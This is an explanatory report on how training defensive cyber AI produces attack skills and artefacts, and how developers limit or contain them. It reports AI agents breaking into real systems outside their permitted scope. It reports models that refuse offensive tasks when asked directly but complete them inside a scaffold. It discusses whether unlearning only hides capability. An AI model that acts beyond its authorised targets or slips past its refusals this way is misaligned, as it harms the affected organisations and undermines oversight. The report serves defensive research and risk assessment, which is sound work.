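# Containing the Attack Skills Produced by Training AI for Cyber Defence

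## Why defensive AI is trained on attacks and what the training leaves behind

Defensive cyber AI systems find and fix software flaws, detect intruders or protect computer networks. There are two main kinds. The first is the autonomous network defender, which watches a network and decides when to isolate a machine, restore it or leave it alone. Researchers often train these defenders by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, against a simulated intruder. The second is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots, which developers train further to search code for flaws, write repairs and test running systems for weaknesses. Both kinds learn from attacks, and the training can leave behind skills and files that an attacker would also find useful.

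A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability. Someone who steals a working exploit has much less work left to do before breaking into a system than someone who steals a list of vulnerabilities.

### Network defenders and their sparring partners

In reinforcement learning the program that makes the decisions, called the agent, picks an action, sees some of the result and receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds it adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) so as to collect as much reward as it can. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, give a typical scoring scheme for a network defender: minus 2 when a machine is compromised, minus 1 for restoring a machine, plus 0.1 for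 not intervening. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, sits a little below one. With γ at 0.99, a penalty a hundred steps further on still counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. That gives the defender a reason to pay one point for a restoration now if it prevents several two-point losses later.

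Without an attacker, the defender would never lose those two points, and its best policy would be to do nothing. This is the basic reason for training on attacks. Researchers call the AI system that plays the attacker the red agent and the one that plays the defender the blue agent. Some set-ups add green agents, which imitate ordinary users. The red agent is part of the blue agent's environment and determines which threats the blue agent meets. Hicks and colleagues warn that a simplistic or predictable red agent produces brittle defences.

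Agents make mistakes as they learn, and hospitals and banks don't want those mistakes on a working network, so most of this training happens in a simulator, a program that models a network abstractly. The scenario that researchers have used most is CAGE 2, a competition task built on CybORG, a simulator from Australia's defence science agency. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes a network of 13 machines in three subnets, where the defender sees 52 bits of information, four for each machine. The simulator contains no real software to break, so an attack only changes the recorded state of a machine from clean to compromised. The moves of the red agent, which plays the attacker, still correspond to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real attackers behave. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber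 Agents* (2026) traces the usual course of a game, from one user's machine through the company servers to an operational server that the attacker wants to disrupt.

Such training leaves little that a criminal would want. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), for instance, each blue agent trained for 500,000 steps, or 2,500 games of 200 steps, against a red agent that followed hand-written rules and learned nothing. Each blue agent ended up as a set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which encode a choice among defensive moves. A defensive agent can also have very few weights. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, counted 20,938 in the agent that won the CAGE 2 competition, compared with 8.2 million in the Go program AlphaGo.

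Researchers have good defensive reasons to want more realistic training. An agent can learn the quirks of a simulator and then fail on a real network, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. Hicks and colleagues therefore recommend training, ideally, on virtual machines running real software. This kind of setup is called a cyber range, an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for practising attack and defence, where commands have their real effects. The same researchers also recommend, where feasible, red agents that learn alongside the blue ones. *NetForge RL* (2026) already offers this in a simulator through self-play, in which agents improve by competing against one another, and it comes with a responsible-use statement. Lohn and colleagues leave open whether good defenders need capable attackers to train against. Still, each step towards realism that helps the defender also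 makes the red side's experience more like a real break-in.

Some of the attack material comes from outside the training. Adversary emulation means imitating the known behaviour of real attackers to test or train a defence. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* presents it as a way for defenders to test their networks and products against realistic behaviour, so that they learn to recognise how attackers act instead of only looking for one known tool. The plans in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's public *Adversary Emulation Library* include source code and commands. A range that uses them contains attack code before any agent is trained, although a thief would gain little by copying material that is already public.

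### Language models that look for flaws

A language model becomes an agent when the software around it lets it run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. The record of those commands, outputs and decisions is called a trajectory. Developers keep trajectories to see what went wrong and also train models on them, often with reinforcement learning, so the two kinds of defensive AI overlap in method. They also overlap in role, since a language model can play the red agent on a range.

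Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their work as defensive, but what goes into their training differs a good deal. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small team trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find vulnerabilities in code, patch them and test simulated security infrastructure for weaknesses. The team deliberately left out work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and malware. By contrast, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model offered to approved defenders and trained on tasks that include finding zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws for which the software's maker has no fix, usually because it does not know of them) and developing exploit chains, which combine several flaws into one attack.

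Leaving attack tasks out of training does not guarantee that a model will lack attack skills either. Security people train and compete on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a player breaks into a prepared target to retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic says that Claude's ability to solve these tasks arose as a by-product of making a generally useful assistant. Some attack skill was therefore present before the defensive training began, which makes it harder to say what that training added.

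AI tools for repairing software produce exploits because automated searches raise false alarms, and the most convincing way to show that a flaw is real is to exploit it. *AI for Cyber Defense*, a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes AI systems that write a proof of concept, a small demonstration exploit, to confirm or reject a suspected flaw. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, reports that Google's repair agent CodeMender routinely builds and runs exploits in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that the customer manages. The same exploit can then test the repair, because it should fail once the flaw is fixed. A repair tool that does these checks may well leave more working exploits on disk than one that skips them.

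### A hospital's network after a week of training

The hospital in the following example and its numbers are invented, but parts of the example already exist. *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* announces up to $43 million from ARPA-H, the US health research agency, for automated defence of hospital equipment. One funded team, at Northeastern University, is to build digital twins (detailed software copies) of devices across an entire hospital system. The *CASTLE* programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, is developing a toolkit that creates realistic network environments and trains defensive agents in them.

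A hospital hires a contractor to train a network defender. The contractor builds a cyber range that copies the hospital's patient records system, staff laptops and infusion pumps, with the same software versions and settings. The red agent starts as a freely downloadable language model, and the contractor trains it further on its own successful break-ins. The blue agent is a small neural network that chooses among fixed moves such as isolating or restoring a machine. Ten copies of the range run in parallel for seven days. Each game takes twenty minutes, so each copy completes 504 games, for a total of 5,040. Every six hours, the contractor saves a checkpoint of each agent, which is a copy of its weights at that moment.

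On the eighth day the hospital receives its blue agent. The contractor's disks hold rather more:

| On disk | What it contains | Use to an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 red checkpoints | Weights of a model trained to break into networks | High, and well beyond this hospital if the skill carries over |
| 28 blue checkpoints | Weights of the defender | Moderate: an intruder could rehearse against a copy and find what it misses |
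| Trajectories of 5,040 games | The agents' commands and what came back | High where the red agent won: a worked solution, and training data for another model |
| Exploits | Code that worked on the copied machines | High until the affected organisations install a fix |
| Undisclosed vulnerabilities | Notes on flaws that the software's maker has not heard of | High against anyone who runs the same software |
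| The scenario | Network map, software versions, settings, accounts | High against this hospital, slight elsewhere |
| Reward function and training settings | Scoring rules and program options | Slight |

All of these are training artefacts, meaning anything the training leaves behind. Their value depends on the thief. A gang that has already picked this hospital would probably take the scenario, because it maps the hospital's network. A thief willing to attack any hospital would prefer the exploits and the undisclosed vulnerabilities, because other hospitals use the same pumps. The exploits and vulnerabilities lose value as fixes spread, and the scenario becomes outdated as the hospital changes its network. Nobody can issue a patch against stolen weights.

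The stock of undisclosed vulnerabilities can grow large. OpenAI reports that after training GPT-5.6-Cyber, its staff used the model to find more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel (the core) of one popular operating system. Each could let a user gain permissions the system should deny. OpenAI is working with partners and open-source developers to get the vulnerabilities fixed, and the list needs guarding until they are.

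In 2023, Lohn and colleagues wrote that offensive agents could cause significant harm if leaked or stolen, and that developers should therefore delete or secure them. They also wrote that defensive agents need protection because an adversary could reverse-engineer one. Their warning covers only the agents, which take up two rows of the table. If the contractor deletes every red checkpoint but keeps the trajectories, a thief who steals them may be able to train a reasonably good replacement.

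### Transfer, leak and out-of-range action

Three different things can go wrong at this hospital. Transfer means that skill gained in one kind of task or environment shows up in another. For example, a model trained to defend can now attack, or a red agent that practised on one network can break into others. A leak occurs when a training artefact reaches people who were not meant to have it. Out-of-range action occurs when an agent acts on real systems outside the network it had permission to attack. Any one of these can happen without the others, though people often treat them as a single risk "that the AI gets out".

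Evidence of transfer has to come from measuring how well a model performs tasks an attacker would need done, such as writing exploits or taking over a test network. Ideally, the model is tested before and after the training, on targets it has not met. The hospital's blue agent would be an easy case because its list of moves contains no attacks. Lohn and colleagues also noted that agents of this type struggled when their simulated surroundings changed even slightly. Neither point is very reassuring about language models, which can write any command. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that the planning, memory and tool use that make such agents good at defence can be used equally well for attack.

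Refusals are poor evidence about transfer. When OpenAI gave its models a set of requests for advanced attack work, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent. Yet Sol did best on one hard test of exploit development under the standard turn limit, so it could do the work but mostly refused. Testers therefore use reduced-safeguard tests, in which they switch off refusals or misuse filters to measure full capability. The controls relevant to transfer are the choice of training tasks and, once a model has the skill, limits on who may use it.

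A leak does not depend on a model's skill. A leaked text file containing the hospital's network map is harmful whether or not the red agent ever won a game, and even a perfect score on a capability test would not show that someone had copied the file. Access records and copies that turn up elsewhere can reveal a leak. The controls are the usual ones for sensitive files, namely restricting access, encrypting and deleting. Deliberate publication is not a leak, whether or not it is wise. DARPA, for example, plans to publish datasets that the CASTLE toolkit generates so that others can measure their defences against them.

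Out-of-range action depends on where an agent's commands can go. In a pure simulator, the red agent cannot reach a real machine. On the hospital's range it might, if the copied settings still contain the address of the live records system and something connects the two networks. The agent would need no new ability or stolen file to attack that system, because it would be doing what the contractor trained it to do, but against the wrong computer. AI agents broke into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026. Records of the agent's commands and of the traffic that crossed the edge of the range can provide evidence of such action. OpenAI advises its customers to run security work without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet, to specify which systems an agent may touch, and to test the sandbox's boundaries regularly.

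## What attack skills each kind of training produces

A red agent can only learn to use the actions that its training environment gives it. If "exploit" is a menu item that changes one entry in a table, the agent learns when to pick that item, whereas an agent with a command line connected to real software learns what to type. For containment, the available actions matter more than the learning method or the number of games the agent has won.

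### Simulators

CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released as open-source code in 2021, is one of the more abstract training environments. It models the stage after a break-in, when an intruder controls one computer in a company network and tries to take over others. The red agent can attack the machine it is on, attack another machine, or connect to one with credentials it has found. Each vulnerability is a short entry with a condition (which machines have the flaw), a probability of success and a result, such as a leaked password or control of the machine.

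Suppose one entry in the simulator covers every machine with an old file-sharing program and has a success probability of 0.8. When the red agent picks it, the simulator checks that the target has the program, then draws a random number to decide whether to mark the machine as taken. This practice teaches the agent which machine to attack next. Writing a working exploit for the program takes detailed knowledge that the simulator doesn't contain, so the agent can't learn to write one there.

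An agent trained on test networks can learn to attack them fairly well. On one small example network, the best possible attack took about 20 actions, people needed about 50 on their first attempt, and an agent acting at random took about 500 steps. Microsoft found that some learning algorithms gradually reached human level on its test networks. An agent trained on a network of size 4 also did well on one of size 10 with the same structure, so it had learned more than a fixed list of moves.

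Microsoft presented the simulation's abstraction as a safeguard against misuse of agents trained in it, writing that its "highly abstract nature prohibits direct application to real-world systems". That seems right for direct application. But the same passage lists the lack of realism among the limitations that later contributors might address, so other researchers have good reasons to make the simulation more realistic, which would weaken the safeguard.

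The standard attackers in the CAGE challenges, which use the CybORG simulator, do not learn. The organisers write these red agents for each scenario, and competitors build a blue agent to beat them (*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023). In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) print the fourth challenge's entire attacker as a table of probabilities. They changed six of the table's eight rows by hand and made the attacker return more often to machines it already held. Losses rose about sixfold for the two defenders that researchers most often use for comparison. The change involved no training, and the new attacker was no more able to break into a real computer than the old one.

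In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) examined two leading CAGE 2 defenders (blue agents) by recording the true state of every machine before each of the defender's moves. The defenders generally cleared an intrusion within one or two steps. Their decoys, fake services that waste an attacker's attempts, blocked up to 94 per cent of the exploits that would have given the attacker full control of a machine straight away.

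Many of their other moves achieved nothing. Attempts to remove an intruder made up about 56 per cent of the winning team's moves, yet only 0.26 per cent of its moves were removals on a machine where the intruder had the kind of access that removal can end. This is partly because the scoring doesn't penalise decoys or pointless removals. The scripted attackers wasted moves too. They tended to repeat an attack that had just failed, and 40 to 45 per cent of their attempts to gain full control were on machines they already fully controlled. The defenders' habits suit this game, and it isn't obvious that they would help a defender elsewhere, let alone an attacker. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

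CyberBattleSim could at first train only attackers. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, added a trainable defender and then let the two sides learn together. They tested the results against a red agent that had trained alone:

| Defence | Red agent's average score | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 321 | ± 34 |
| Blue agent trained against a random attacker | 127 | ± 52 |
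| Blue agent trained jointly with a learning red agent | 99 | ± 23 |

Kunz and colleagues conclude that joint training strengthens the defender. The evidence is modest, because the last two intervals overlap and the rival blue agent had faced only random moves. The researchers also say that a strong red agent trained separately could have the same effect, so the result is better evidence for practising against a capable attacker than for joint training itself.

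The red agent did not clearly benefit from training against the blue agent. In the first attempt it became much worse, because the blue agent kept breaking a rule that 60 per cent of the network must stay available. Each violation ended the game before the red agent could learn much, and it finished with a score of 6 on an undefended network. A team that trains both agents to improve its defence may not produce a stronger attacker, and a stronger attacker would matter little in a simulator this abstract.

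This is harder to judge when the attacker is a language model. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, with about 7 billion weights, to plan attacks on simulated defenders in CAGE 4 and a similar simulator, CyberWheel. The planner proposes a strategy, and a second model, which does not learn, turns it into a Python program. The planner then learns from the program's score against the defender. The trained planner worsened the results of four CAGE 4 defenders by 628 per cent on average and learned to avoid decoys.

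These programs use only the functions that the simulator provides, so a thief could not run one against a company. Nor could a thief run the more than 13,000 trajectories that the team released, which record simulator moves and no real commands. That limit does not apply to the planner's weights, because a general language model can do more than choose from the simulator's functions. Practice at outwitting simulated defenders might make it a better planner elsewhere, but scores from two simulators can't show whether it does.

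### Translating a policy into real commands

A policy from a simulator needs translators before it can act anywhere else. Write π for the policy, which takes a situation and picks an action. One translator, φ, puts what the agent sees in the new environment into the terms of the old one. The other, ψ, turns the chosen action into something the new environment accepts. The action that the agent finally takes in situation s is

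a = ψ(π(φ(s)))

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, tested how well attack skills transfer between simulators without retraining. They trained a red agent in CyberWheel, and it won 45.2 per cent of its games in another simulator, NetSecGame. Random play won 0.2 per cent, and the policy without proper translation won 13.5 per cent. In CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel, the agent won all 20 test games with a learned component that made the two simulators' observations look alike, and none without it.

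So translators let attack policies move between simulators. It is much less certain that the policies can move to real software. Saika and colleagues found that the agent's mix of actions was similar to that of a policy running on virtual machines, but this doesn't show that its attacks would succeed. They write that direct emulation "remains an open challenge", partly because exploits fail when software versions don't match and because real systems respond late or unpredictably.

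*CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) defines every action both as a change of state for a simulator and as a real command for an emulator, which runs the same scenario on virtual machines. The researchers trained 21 red agents in the simulator and ran each of them ten times in the emulator. The agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs (66 per cent). Nearly half succeeded every time, and four never did. At least one agent failed because it had learned a quirk of the simulator that the emulator did not share.

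The test was easy. The network had three machines, including the attacker's, and the targets had weak passwords and a well-known flaw. The exploits came from a professional penetration-testing toolkit (software that security staff use to test their own defences). The agent had to choose the right tool, timing and settings, which is a real but narrow skill.

This also shows that abstraction is a safeguard only while the policy is on its own. Once someone has connected the simulator's moves to working tools, the same weights can act on real machines, possibly without retraining. Anyone who assesses a simulator-trained red agent should therefore check what is stored with it, including any code that connects it to tools. Such an agent also can't be relied on to refuse a harmful task. Saika and colleagues prefer agents of this kind for security testing partly because language models may refuse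 to continue halfway through a task.

### Emulated networks

Training directly on virtual machines removes most of the translation problem, but it is slow because every command takes as long as it would on a real computer. CyGIL, a training environment from Canada's defence research agency, speeds up training by building its simulator from records of the emulated network. *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) used a network of nine machines in four subnets. The red agent started with control of one machine and had to reach the server that manages accounts for the whole network. It could choose from 16 attack techniques, which came to several hundred variants once it had filled in the details.

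The researchers logged 157,000 steps of agents acting in the emulator and counted what followed each action. If C(x, a, x′) is the number of times that action a in situation x led to situation x′, the simulator uses the probability

P(x′ | x, a) = C(x, a, x′) / C(x, a)

where C(x, a) counts all the times an agent took that action in that situation. If a command worked in 30 of 40 recorded attempts, it works three times in four in the simulator. One learning algorithm that had needed nine days in the emulator finished in about 17 minutes in the simulator, and another went from 12 days to 26 minutes. All the trained agents then carried out the best known attack in the emulated network, in more than 50 test games, and nobody had to adapt them first.

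The saving is smaller than it looks, because the minutes leave out the time spent collecting the 157,000 steps. More importantly, the simulator was a statistical copy of the network on which the researchers then tested the agents. The experiment shows that an attack policy can transfer intact from a simulator to real commands when the simulator is built from the target's own records. It gives no evidence about networks the agent has not encountered. Li and colleagues write that an agent trained in an abstract simulator "cannot be used directly in the real network", because the simulator's actions and observations are too different from the real ones.

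An outside attacker would rarely have such records, since collecting them means running many thousands of commands on the target or a faithful copy of it. The contractor in the hospital example does have them, because the logs from its range record how the hospital's network responds to attack. A red agent trained on this range could be dangerous to the hospital even if it were nearly useless against a bank, and someone else might be able to use the logs to train another one in minutes.

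Some recent work skips the separate simulator stage. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains a defender in an emulated company network with real software and imitation users. The defender learns mostly from sequences of events that a learned model of the network generates, so it needs fewer slow interactions with the machines. The learned model is another training artefact to protect, because it holds information about how the network behaves.

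However, realistic defensive training doesn't always need an attacker that learns. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and tested them on Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. The test network had 37 virtual machines, and an existing automated tool attacked it for two hours at a time. The best of the trained defenders did better than a hand-written one, and five people experienced in reading security logs did better than both. The automated defenders could only switch machines off or block their traffic. Only the tool could attack, and the experiment did not improve its abilities.

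Training an intrusion detector can produce even less attack skill. Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, ran scripted attacks alongside simulated users in an emulated network, then recorded and labelled the traffic. A detector trained on these recordings can sort traffic into harmless and malicious, although detection collapsed when the mix of ordinary traffic changed. The detector has no means of attacking anything, so in this case the attack scripts need guarding more than the trained model does.

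These two projects suggest that the hospital's contractor could contain attack skills more easily by training the blue agent against a fixed attack tool. If the tool gives the blue agent enough practice, the contractor doesn't need to train a red agent, so there are no red checkpoints to steal. The risk, which Hicks and colleagues warned about, is that the defender copes only with attackers it can predict.

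### Language models

A language model at a command line works with real commands and real output, so it needs neither φ nor ψ. Whatever it learns on a range is already in a form it could use on other networks, although these may have different software, watchful staff or better defences.

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives an example from the summer of 2025. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 for adversary emulation against a detailed physical and digital model of a water treatment plant. They gave Claude some prepared tools through a scaffold, the software that turns a language model into an agent. The laboratory estimates that Claude reconstructed an attack in three hours, work that would otherwise have taken several weeks. When one of the tools failed during a run, Claude switched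 to another known method without being told to.

The laboratory added tools to Sonnet 4, a general model that nobody had trained for this plant, so the result doesn't measure what defensive training adds. It does show that such work needed little special training, even with a model that Anthropic no longer counts among its most advanced. The scaffold also needs protection, since it contains ready-made attack tools and instructions for using them.

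*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of the overlap between defence and attack. Of the 113 systems it covers that apply language-model agents to security work, it classes 60 (53 per cent) as directly offensive or broadly dual-use, meaning useful for both attack and defence. Of 47 purely offensive systems, 39 ran from start to finish without human approval, compared with 5 of 35 purely defensive ones.

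The count covers published research systems and does not measure how well they work or how many people use them. Many of the offensive systems exist to help organisations test themselves. Still, the count suggests that the label "built for security research" is a poor guide to whether a system can attack. Shahriar and colleagues also report a study in which models often refused offensive tasks when people asked them directly but completed the same tasks inside a scaffold.

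The survey also shows that the two research traditions focus on different parts of an attack. CyberBattleSim and CyGIL start after the break-in and train the agent to spread through a network. Among the papers on language-model agents, 52 cover finding vulnerabilities and 50 cover exploiting them, while only 13 cover what an attacker does afterwards. A range like the hospital's, where a language model practises whole intrusions, covers both parts, so it could produce an attacker skilled in more stages of an attack than either tradition usually does.

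### How the builders of training environments handle the risk

Microsoft relied on abstraction, which is harder to use as environments become more realistic. Skandylas and Asplund (2026) needed a different safeguard for the generator they present in *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios*. It designs company networks with goals for an attacker to reach, and the same scenario can run in a simulator or on virtual machines. They released it with 100,000 sample networks. In their ethics statement, they accept that people could use the work to train malicious red agents, but argue that the benefit is greater because defenders need red agents to study and practise against. To reduce the risk, they filled the dataset with older operating systems and services whose vulnerabilities have long been public and which few organisations should still be running.

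Limiting the sample dataset to old, publicly known vulnerabilities is sensible, because a thief who copies it learns of no undisclosed flaws, and any exploits that work on it should fail against up-to-date systems. Those exploits may still work in hospitals, which often keep old equipment running for years. An agent that practises on old flaws also still learns how to explore a network, recognise an opening and recover from a failed attempt, and a language model might apply those skills to newer software. The limit also covers only the sample data. Skandylas and Asplund designed the generator so that users can add new components with a few lines of text, and those users choose how recent the vulnerabilities are.

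Masukawa and colleagues released Trident's code and trajectories, and argue that the same platform could train defenders to withstand adaptive attackers. Releasing them openly is easier to justify than it would be for a cyber range, because the recorded attacks work only in a simulator. NetForge RL's responsible-use statement is a weaker measure than abstraction or the use of old software, because it depends on users choosing to follow it.

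The table lists the main kinds of training from most abstract to most realistic. The last column shows which artefact to protect first.

| Training type | Realism of actions | Attack skill produced | Artefact that matters most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator with a scripted attacker (CAGE) | Changes of state | None | Blue agent's weights, which an intruder could rehearse against |
| Simulator with a learning red agent (CyberBattleSim) | Changes of state | Choosing which machine to attack next, in the simulator's own terms | Any translator that links its moves to real tools |
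| Simulator with a language model as planner (Trident) | Programs that use only the simulator's functions | Strategy against simulated defenders; effect on real attacks unknown | Planner's weights |
| Simulator paired with an emulated network (CybORG, CyGIL) | Real commands from a fixed list | Working sequences of attack against a known network | Logs and the copy of the network, together with the red agent's weights |
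| Emulated network with a scripted or automated attack tool (Crate, the Thales gym of Hürten and colleagues) | Real attacks, but the attacker does not learn | None beyond what the tool could already do | The attack tool or scripts |
| Language model trained on a cyber range | Any command the model can write | Finding and exploiting flaws and spreading through networks, possibly including unfamiliar ones | Red agent's weights and successful trajectories, plus any exploits that still work |

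## Choosing how much attack training a defensive model gets

Anyone who trains a language model for defence has to decide how many attack tasks to include. The options range from trying to make the model worse at cyber work to deliberately training an attacker and keeping it contained. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken several positions between these extremes, sometimes changing their approach from one model to the next.

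### Making a model worse at cyber work

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to weaken them more than its other skills. A week earlier, the company had announced that it would limit the release of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first. Opus 4.7 was the first of these models. It was less skilled at cyber work than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so comparing the two can't show whether the experiments worked.

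One way a developer might remove cyber skill from a model is to filter the training data. A classifier, a program that sorts text, picks out documents on the unwanted subject, and the developer trains the model from scratch without them. Anthropic tried this in 2025 and reported that its models knew less harmful information and were otherwise no less capable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models with 6.9 billion weights trained on data without hazardous biology. The missing knowledge stayed suppressed through up to 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore it. The models could still use such biology when someone supplied it in the prompt.

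That limit is probably more serious in cyber security. A vulnerability sits in the code that the agent is reading, and the software's manual is often easy to find online, so the task supplies much of what a filter would have removed. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) raises the related objection that many attacks come from reasoning about how a system works, and that deleting examples of exploits leaves that ability in place.

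Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that labelling harmful text is expensive at scale. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, so even a little mislabelled text could bring back a dangerous capability. Cyber knowledge is especially hard to label because so much of it is ordinary programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as its example of the trade-off, since the skill is highly valuable to legitimate users but some of them could use it to attack. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer filter that works on tokens (fragments of words) instead of whole documents. The researchers tested it on medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They concede that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, but still consider it safer than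 the safeguards developers can add after training.

A cheaper method, called unlearning, starts with a finished model and trains it to do badly on one subject while doing well on the rest. In its simplest form, the developer adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_keep(θ) − λ · L_forget(θ)

L_keep is the model's error on material it should still know, and L_forget is its error on material it should forget. Because of the minus sign, training rewards errors on the material to be forgotten, and λ sets how strongly. The model retains that material if λ is too small, and loses related knowledge as well if λ is too large.

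Both failures appear in *AGT^AO* (2026), which compares unlearning methods on a model with seven billion weights. A method that used only the second term left the model writing broken text that still contained the key words. With some variants that also protected other knowledge, the model still revealed the central point of the answer. Another method cut the model's score on college computer science questions from 50 to 15, below the 25 expected from guessing among four options. The paper's own method left the score at 51. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) also reports a large drop in scores on questions about attacks, with little drop on general or harmless computing questions.

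So unlearning doesn't have to ruin a model's knowledge of computing. But these tests mostly measure how a model answers questions, and an attacker would care about what an agent can do over several hours with a command line. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, asks whether current methods remove knowledge or only stop the model from expressing it under ordinary prompts. If the knowledge is still there, someone who steals the weights might recover the skill.

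A newer method aims to store knowledge of each dangerous subject in a part of the model that the developer can remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and code, and routed what it learned about four further subjects, including cybersecurity, into separate modules. Removing a module took away the matching capability. The remaining model was about as hard to retrain on that subject as a model trained on filtered data, and much harder than one that had gone through unlearning.

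Anthropic, whose researchers took part in this work, explains the appeal of modules by comparing them with filtering, which produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities. A developer who wants one version for security staff and another for the public would have to train twice with filtering, but only once with modules. AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that the method worked in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and calls the research preliminary. That seems right for cyber security in particular, since models of this size are much weaker than those that now write exploits. Nobody yet knows how much programming skill a leading model would lose if its cyber module were removed.

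### Leaving cyber tasks out

A simpler approach is to leave cyber tasks out of the training and remove nothing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) states that the company "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8, and describes the resulting model as not advancing the frontier in risky dual-use capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports the company's safety tests, attributes any cyber skill the model has to general improvement.

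There was a lot of it. The table compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger model for cyber work. All the scores come from tests with reduced safeguards, so refusals and misuse filters did not lower them.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model at least found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
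| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz measures discovery most directly, because the model gets a starting point in one of 228 open-source projects and no hints about what is wrong. Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but turned far fewer of them into complete exploits. Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the Firefox test, but that test is weaker evidence about discovery because the model starts with a set of known crashes. It mainly measures how well the model chooses a promising flaw and develops it, and Opus 5 did much worse at this than Mythos 5.

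The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more useful to a developer deciding whether to leave out cyber tasks, because neither model had cyber training. Opus 4.8 produced 22 complete Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, and the newer model, whose system card came out only two months later, produced 131. A developer who leaves out cyber training therefore can't assume that the next model will be about as harmless as the last.

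The omission may have made Opus 5 weaker at exploits. The model is comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests, including AI research, so its weakness at exploits doesn't seem to reflect lower ability overall. But the two models may differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one training decision.

The gap also shrank when the task was to attack a whole network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges and found that it performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. On a second range, which had some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model the institute had tested. It failed to complete the third, a copy of an industrial control system. The institute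 judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it was inside. The ranges had no active defenders, and the agent received a starting point and an objective, so the results don't show that the model could get into a well-run company by itself.

Anthropic therefore did not rely on the omission alone. It lets every Opus 5 user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its filters block exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to need those searches because they often lack the source code. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5.

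General training does not always improve attack skill. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), an account of training several models for cyber work, compares the same models before and after extra coding practice. The effect on capture-the-flag tasks ranged from a substantial loss to a clear gain, depending on whether the practice material taught the security reasoning that the tasks needed. The jump between two Opus models is therefore a reason to test every new model, but it does not predict how much the next one will gain.

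### Training only defensive tasks

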